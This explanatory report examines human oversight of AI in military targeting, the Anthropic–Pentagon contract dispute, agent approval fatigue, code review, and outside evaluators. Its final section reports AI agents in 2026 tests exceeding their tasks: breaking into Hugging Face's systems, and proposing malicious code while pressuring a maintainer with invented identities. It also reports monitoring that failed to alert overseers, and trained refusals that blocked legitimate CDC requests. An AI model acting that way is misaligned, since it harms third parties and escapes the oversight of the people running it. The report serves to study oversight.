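Israel's army had faced similar questions two years earlier. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published Yuval Abraham's account of Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspects early in the Gaza war, and that the army knew that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. The main check was whether the target was a man, and one officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval.

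An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name reviews 180 an hour, and about 18 of those are wrong if the 10% figure is right. Checking the target's sex would catch only the mistakes in which the software had flagged a woman. If the software had confused a man with a militant of the same name, he would pass the check however careful the officer was. More time would have helped only if officers had used it to examine something else, such as the intelligence behind the rating.

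The army denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The army's rules may well require this, but some officers may still have skipped it in the first weeks of the war. Records of how long each approval took would help to settle whether they did, but the army has not published them.

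Minab and Lavender involve different errors. At Minab the military correctly located a building but was wrong about its use. In Gaza, by the officers' account, the software estimated whether a person belonged to an armed group, which nobody could see in an image. The 10% figure also leaves out relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on correctly identified militants.

### Why Petrov doubted the alarm

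People who want a human in charge of nuclear weapons often think of Stanislav Petrov. In September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet early warning centre when its computers reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. Petrov correctly judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

He later gave several reasons for his doubt. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar, which worked independently of the satellites, showed nothing. Even so, he said he was only about 50% sure.

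Petrov had evidence that did not come from the system he was checking, as did the screeners in Allegheny County but not the officers who described Lavender. The recipients of the ship report had less to help them check it. They could compare it with other intelligence on the same ship, but they had no special reason to if they did not know that a chatbot was involved.

Petrov's story is weak evidence that people in general will make good decisions in an emergency. The world remembers him because he guessed correctly, and he said that colleagues with purely military training might have passed the alarm on. An officer who had the same doubts about a real attack would have made a terrible mistake. His case is a stronger argument for giving the person on duty a second, independent sensor than for relying on that person's character.

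In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, although it is not a treaty and has no means of verification. It does not cover the information people read before they decide. Keating argues that the incident with the Chinese ship involved no machine with authority to use force, yet could still have led to a confrontation between the United States and China.

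### The case for using AI anyway

Soon after the strike on Minab, Albergotti (2026) argued in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that AI would probably not have made this error. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blamed human analysts who had missed changes in satellite images or failed to update the database. An internet search could have revealed the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings.

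The best argument for AI in targeting is that software can compare thousands of old and new images, a task people do badly because they get bored. But it is easy to say in hindsight which search would have found the school. A fair test would run the software on the whole target list and count the civilian buildings it found, the ones it missed and the military sites it wrongly marked as civilian.

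There is more evidence about the speed of AI-assisted targeting than about its accuracy. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that a US Army corps using Maven could match the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. She measured efficiency, not whether the targets were correct. The same year, Bloomberg reported the corps's estimate that people correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. That estimate predates the versions of Maven used in Iran, and identifying a tank in the open is a different task from noticing that a school's database entry is out of date.

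*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined civilian harm in Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017. It found that harm increased, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This does not show that AI caused the increase, because the military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, and President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017. But it does put the burden of proof on those who claim that the technology has already made strikes safer.

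Shabibi also describes a 2019 attack in Syria, during the raid on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. The strike killed two men and severed the arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he is telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was in the judgement about who was inside.

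Civilian deaths can rise even when targeting becomes more accurate. If staff choose 300 targets and 2% are wrong, they hit six wrong places. If better software halves the error rate but lets them choose 1,000 targets, they hit ten. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on whether the additional 700 strikes were worth making, given the aims of the war.

The argument from speed is strongest in defence. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears on a ship's radar 27 kilometres away arrives in 90 seconds. Navies have therefore long used guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, with a person supervising. Automated defences also make mistakes. In 2003 American Patriot batteries mistook a British and an American aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. But everyone on board a ship can die if it responds too late to a missile, whereas the strike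 on the school in Minab could have waited a day because the school was a fixed site. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which was a reason to strike missile launchers quickly. Leaving one fixed site with an outdated record off the first day's list would probably have made little difference to that aim.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as well as realistic testing and training. Senior officials must review most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, once before development and again before use. Some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks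 are exempt from this review.

The directive does not define "appropriate". It sets no minimum time per target, no limit on how many targets one person may approve, and no list of what that person must have seen. American diplomats defended this in 2018, arguing that no fixed level of judgement suits every situation. They have a point, since a ship's crew cannot spend ten minutes reviewing each incoming missile. But it is very hard to show that anyone has broken such a flexible standard, and a commander who approves a thousand strikes in a day could claim to have met it. The Pentagon could keep the flexibility and still require minimum checks for fixed buildings, such as a recent image and a search of other databases.

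The directive also concerns weapons, and neither the chatbot nor Maven is a weapon under its definition. If people choose a target and fire a Tomahawk at it, the special review for autonomous weapons does not apply, whatever software helped them choose. A source familiar with current policy told CNN that there is "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop will prevent civilian casualties. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has pushed for faster adoption of AI. Under its January 2026 strategy, it aims to give AI models to three million civilian and military personnel, and in March it made Maven a permanent programme with long-term funding.

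The laws of war apply whether or not a computer was involved. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target. It found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The mission cannot punish anyone or change American procedures.

Congress could at least obtain the facts by forcing the Pentagon to release its Minab report. In October, Pentagon officials intended to hold the report back until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Members of the House and Senate have put clauses into their draft defence bills to force its release. The House version would give the Pentagon 30 days after the report is complete. Officials involved say it has been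 all but complete for months, but the Pentagon says the investigation is still going on. The Pentagon could therefore delay the start of the 30 days as long as it decides when the report is complete.

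## Anthropic and the Pentagon: whether a supplier may set limits on use

The Pentagon's directive does not fix how much human judgement a strike needs. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, tried to set two firmer limits by contract. It would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop both limits. When the company refused, the government tried to cut it off from federal business and from every military contractor. Two federal courts have reached opposite results on those measures, and the litigation was still open in late November.

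### Two exceptions in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov. In July 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August.

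Anthropic's customers agree to a usage policy. The military's version was looser than the commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but always prohibited the two uses now in dispute. Those prohibitions were in force when the Pentagon gave the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In its records from before March 2026, the Pentagon identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic.

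In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, and officials asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

### The ultimatum of February 2026

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term or be declared a supply chain risk. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that, in making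 both threats, Hegseth was treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred anyone who does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would prevent a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

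The war against Iran began the next day. A month later the Pentagon was still using Claude to support the bombing, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

The government produced its reasons after announcing the decision. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo that called the company "hostile" and warned that it could disable Claude during an operation. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

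### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the measures | 8 April: judges refuse to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: measures unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2–1 |

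In California, Lin held that § 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. Michael's memo had listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

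The appeals court in Washington applied a broader law. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

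The two courts also disagreed about motive. The majority in Washington concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, which supports that reading. But the Pentagon could have changed suppliers without an order to boot makers, so a dispute over one clause does not explain that order.

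Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic objects that the majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Every developer arranges how its model behaves, so on that reading the law could apply to any of them, and their main protection would be the defence secretary's restraint. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

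For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work. Lin's injunction still protects Anthropic's other business, including with other federal agencies.

### What the supplier knows

Anthropic's case on weapons rests on its knowledge of Claude, which it trains and tests, so it sees failures that a customer may not. Amodei wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons may one day be vital to national defence, and said the Pentagon had declined his offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable. His statement contains no test results, so readers cannot tell how unreliable Claude is or how reliable it would need to be.

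On surveillance, he argues that the law has not caught up with the technology. The American government can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Until now, the work involved has limited how many people could be profiled this way. If an analyst needed two hours to turn one person's purchased records into a profile, profiling ten million people would keep 10,000 analysts busy for a year. A thousand copies of a program that took one minute per person would finish in a week. This would be legal under current law, so a contract that allows every lawful use would allow it.

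The Pentagon denied wanting either of the banned uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement, the radio station WFMD reported. He and Amodei may have meant different things by surveillance. Buying a million people's location histories may be legal, even though tapping their phones without a warrant is not.

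Anthropic's expertise supports its limit on weapons much better than its limit on surveillance. Unreliable weapons are a technical problem, and the company would have less reason to object once they worked. Surveillance becomes more dangerous as the model improves, and an AI company knows no better than other citizens how much surveillance a free country should accept.

### Why an elected government objects

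Voters can remove a president and judges can stop him from breaking the law, but nobody elected Amodei. If one supplier may forbid surveillance, another could forbid something most citizens want, such as using its model to defend a particular ally. A commander whose operation depended on a dozen AI products would also have to know the private rules for each one.

Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to phone for permission in real time if it needed an exception. Such a call would be useless on a ship with 90 seconds before a missile arrives. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a policy institute that sides with the government, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses of a product the armed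 forces depend on.

Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operations beyond its usage policy, and the telephone call was part of an offer to relax that policy. More generally, a contractual limit binds the government only if the contract is signed by the government, which can also buy from other suppliers. That answer is convincing as long as those suppliers are nearly as good, but it is weaker once the military has built a product into its systems, as it had with Claude, and needs months to replace it.

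The democratic argument therefore gives the Pentagon a good reason to reject Anthropic's terms, but it does not justify punishing the company for offering them, because the First Amendment also binds elected officials.

### What a supplier can enforce on a classified network

Once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon's systems, it cannot see what users type, change the model or switch it off. Claude Gov records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the software that produces them cannot block anything. A new version is an entirely new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government did not dispute any of this before Judge Lin, and it dropped its claim that the company could interfere during an operation.

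The two limits were therefore promises by the customer, and Anthropic would learn of a breach only if somebody told it. A supplier that cannot see into the network has few ways other than asking to find out whether its customer is keeping the contract, and even asking carried a risk. In his memo, Michael held it against the company that its leadership had "questioned" the use of Claude in an operation. According to his later declaration, an Anthropic executive had made a comment to another software supplier. Amodei had already assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

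The company can control the training, so it can teach a model to refuse certain requests before delivery. These refusals depend on what a request looks like, and the model may not be able to tell its purpose. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. A model could also make the opposite error and comply when it should refuse. For example, a request to put one person's movements in order looks harmless, even if it is one of ten million such requests.

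The majority in Washington treated these trained refusals as the source of the risk. So although a limit trained into the model may partly work, it gives the Pentagon a legal ground for excluding the company, and Anthropic cannot enforce a limit in the contract.

At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her worry is reasonable, because no test can cover every situation a model will encounter. But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other such models. The products of companies that accept the Pentagon's terms are opaque in the same way.

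### The terms that competitors accepted

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. According to OpenAI's published account, the contract permits all lawful purposes and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI announced an added clause against intentional surveillance of Americans. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days earlier, according to Axios.

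OpenAI's weapons clause adds little to the Pentagon's own restrictions, because Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons after senior officials have reviewed them. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so a later relaxation would not apply. It also said that its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety software. That could give OpenAI a technical check that Anthropic lacked, but outsiders cannot tell what the software would block. Amodei, a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked, but outsiders cannot test that claim either.

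A limit set by one supplier protects people only if no comparable supplier will sell without it. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. The measures against the company also gave its rivals a reason not to raise them. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, while it estimated that the full ban would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts about continuing to work with it. Thirty-eight people who work at major AI companies warned Lin's court that the measures would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI.

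### Why neither side should decide alone

A private contract is a poor place to settle how a government may watch its citizens. Only the two parties can enforce it, either can end it, and it lapses when the customer changes supplier. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, and voters could follow the debate over it. Congress could, for example, require a warrant before an agency compiles purchased records into profiles. But Congress has known for years that agencies buy these records, and the purchases remain legal even though, as Amodei notes, members of both parties oppose them. Until Congress acts, someone still has to decide which terms go into contracts.

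Congress had a small part in this case. Section 3252 requires the defence secretary to explain to congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters with no such explanation, and Lin's order refers to Congress's "failure to request further information".

The courts obtained much more through the lawsuits, including Michael's memo, the emails and the government's concessions about how Claude works. But the judges were deciding how the government may treat a supplier, and neither court ruled on whether the military may use AI for the two purposes in dispute. In April the Washington judges declined to intervene during a war merely to prevent a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of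 War*.

| | What it could see | What it could stop | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's behaviour in its own tests | Future sales, but no use of a model already delivered | At once, for a new sale |
| The Pentagon | Every use on its own networks | Any use, and the contract | At once |
| The courts | What the parties filed | Unlawful treatment of the company | 17 days for the first order, about six months for the main rulings |
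| Congress | Six letters without the required reasons | Either use, with any supplier's model | As long as it takes to pass a law |

The limits existed to restrain the Pentagon, but only the Pentagon could both see a forbidden use and stop it immediately. Although Anthropic's refusal made the question public, it could not prevent the Pentagon from using another company's model for either purpose. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. A supplier in Anthropic's position would have little to report, because it cannot see what happens on the network. Congress would learn more if it required the Pentagon to report incidents.

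## People who supervise software agents, and outsiders who supervise AI companies

Anthropic cannot see what Claude does on the Pentagon's classified networks. In an ordinary office, the person best placed to watch an AI system is usually the one who gave it the task. Many of these systems are now agents, which Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines as AI systems with tools that let them take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A chatbot asked about a broken web page suggests a repair, while an agent given one instruction can open the files, change the code, run the tests and try something else if a test fails.

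The simplest way to supervise an agent is to make it ask before it acts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as the original default in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Before the agent ran a command or changed a file, it showed the user what it was about to do, and she clicked to allow or refuse it. But a long task can produce dozens of prompts, which can lead to what Anthropic calls "approval fatigue", when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

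### How experienced users supervise

In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, people supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns (the work between an instruction and the agent stopping), compared with 5% for newcomers.

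Anthropic concludes that these users have moved from approving each step ("in the loop") to watching and stepping in ("on the loop"). That is plausible, since users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. But the data do not show whether they interrupted at the right moments. People who distrusted the agent may also have given up before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

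Agents become harder to monitor as their turns get longer. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October and January the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. That is longer than the half-hour limit on effective monitoring that Bainbridge described.

The agent can also stop itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps when the agent recognizes that it is uncertain, but not when it is confident and wrong, because then it won't ask.

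### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because most commands are harmless and approving them is correct. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run if the tester approved it. They also gave the same commands to "auto mode", a program that checks each action and blocks risky ones. The published totals give this breakdown:

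| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Using both would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone, 943 instead of 937. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

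The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they might have read less carefully than someone whose customer database was. Anthropic also published the result to justify a product change. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since August, and in October the company announced it would extend this default to most Claude apps.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice may be sounder than the experiment suggests, because people seem to take some questions more seriously than others. When Claude presents whole plans for approval, users reject 39% of them. A person who gets three important questions a day may answer them better than one who gets 200 trivial ones.

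### Twice the output and half again as many reviewers

Programmers have a second chance to catch mistakes when a colleague reviews a proposed change, called a pull request, before it joins the shared code. In June 2025 a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling the pull requests they completed each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

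Output per active developer doubled by April 2026, although the researchers cautiously estimate that AI accounts for a 1.46-fold increase. Because the number of developers also grew, total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled.

Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests at the start of this period, there were 310 at the end. Staff were reviewing more than twice as many changes, but the number with no human review had grown ninefold, from 11 to about 99. Human reviews were also less likely to include written comments. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and the rest of the human reviews were approvals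 without comment.

The company did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it does not rule out slower damage, such as code that no employee understands. The AI reviewers may have caught most of what people would have caught, or many of the earlier human reviews may have achieved little.

Public projects show a similar decline among the heaviest users of agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Among "fleet operators", people who run many agents at once, the share of changes reviewed by another person fell from about 50% in early 2024, before these tools, to below 30%. The rate for all changes in early 2024 was roughly 80%, so fleet operators already worked with less review,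 and agents can explain only part of the gap between them and other developers.

AI review has not clearly eased the workload of the remaining human reviewers. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used it reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume. One company, StrongDM, has dropped human review and tells its agents that people must not review their code.

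### Whether overseeing agents wears out the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this goes beyond a shortage of time, because the work of overseeing agents damages the abilities it requires. They extend Bainbridge's argument about process plants in four steps:

1. The user has two jobs. She wants the task finished, and she must also judge whether each step is safe.
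2. The agent produces more plans, actions and text than she can read, so she takes shortcuts. For example, she may assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.
3. The agent does the work she used to do. She gets less practice, and her sense that something looks wrong fades.
4. Developers use approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, the next version may become better at sounding confident.

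The fourth step applies Goodhart's law to the overseer, whose approval is a reasonable proxy for well-checked work until developers optimise for it. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk but do not demonstrate it. Anthropic's experiment supports the second step, since testers caught less as the number of prompts grew. But that is fatigue, which may pass with rest, whereas the third step concerns a lasting loss of skill. The most direct evidence on that comes from medicine.

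In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the medical literature, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared only procedures done without AI, before and after the centres introduced it for routine use. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, the type of growth that matters most, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study did not assign doctors at random, so a change in the patients or the season could also explain the fall.

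Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these seven doctors found growths at about the same rate after the AI was removed as they had at the start.

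The Norwegian trial is larger but does not refute the Polish result. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors runs from a slight improvement to a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall. Skill loss from AI is therefore possible but unproven, even in this procedure. Programmers may be at greater risk, because a doctor with AI still steers the camera and inspects the whole bowel, while a programmer with an agent may write no code for weeks. Testing this would require a similar trial in which programmers return to working without agents after using them.

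One objection to Mitchell and colleagues is that people will learn to supervise agents, as they learned to judge search results. The researchers reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. Anthropic's figures give the objection some support because experienced users changed how they supervise, but it is still unknown whether they supervise better.

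### Keeping overseers alert

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the job. The software could prompt the user to record her own view before showing the agent's recommendation, so that it does not anchor her. Before a serious step, it could offer her several options instead of one to accept or reject. It could also check routine matters automatically and show related changes together, so she can focus on decisions that need judgement.

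Employers could require breaks, share long tasks among several people and have staff regularly do the work without AI. They could also make sure the person who approves an agent's work does not benefit from its approval. A developer with a target for completed pull requests has a reason to approve her agent's work without checking it carefully.

Employers could test whether oversight works by planting known errors, as a bank could with its loan reviewers, and by checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is workplace surveillance, and that staff may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better. Users may also dislike software that slows them down. A company trying to double its output has a reason to skip these measures, although some would help it meet the requirements for high-risk systems in Article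 14 of the AI Act.

### Who noticed the incidents of summer 2026

AI companies test their newest agents with fewer safeguards than customers get, and sometimes let the agents work for days. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Forlini (2026) gives the dates in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

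Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI, which was running the agents responsible. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected. An internal alert on the 19th led OpenAI to evidence on the 20th that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on the 21st.

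OpenAI could have stopped the test at any time, but its monitoring did not alert the researchers in charge. Like Wiener's patient with ataxia, they lacked the feedback they needed. Hugging Face had noticed the attack but could only defend its own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

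OpenAI (2026) disclosed the basic facts on 21 July. Most of the detail came on 26 August, when OpenAI published its report and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published theirs. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7–13 July. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes METR's statement that it took no payment from OpenAI for this work. The events leading up to the attack began in May, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI for information about the earlier weeks. OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it had given the agents.

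On 28 July the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the agents had been acting outside their task since 25 July. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

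In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the outcome depended "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

The maintainer succeeded at the kind of task most of Anthropic's testers failed. One likely reason is that the proposal came from a stranger rather than from the maintainer's own assistant after 50 harmless requests. The maintainer also had no interest in the agent finishing its task, which is the separation of roles Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

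AISI published a detailed account and plans a review by METR. But Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that AISI declined interviews and that the government made no staff available. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed its cases at the end of July, and the Anadolu Agency reported that they dated back to April.

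### Outsiders inside the companies

In all these cases, the organisation that ran the test also held most of the evidence about it. The same is true of many measurements the public relies on, including Anthropic's figures on approvals. On 12 September Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

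METR has six researchers at Anthropic on these terms. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes two security specialists on the arrangement. John Strand calls it exactly the type of oversight people have been asking for. Jacob Krell also welcomes it, but says six people cannot audit such a company because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. The invented lender's ten reviewers had the same problem. A small team can still find a serious fault if it chooses well where to look, but it cannot certify that the rest is sound.

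The other difficulty is financial conflict of interest. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds, which would remove that conflict but limit how many people they could send.

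On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in his blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors are credible but that their access falls short of what Altman promised.

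Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which reposts a CNBC report, quotes one of them as saying that former colleagues are afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, that fear could keep evaluators from learning things that aren't in any document.

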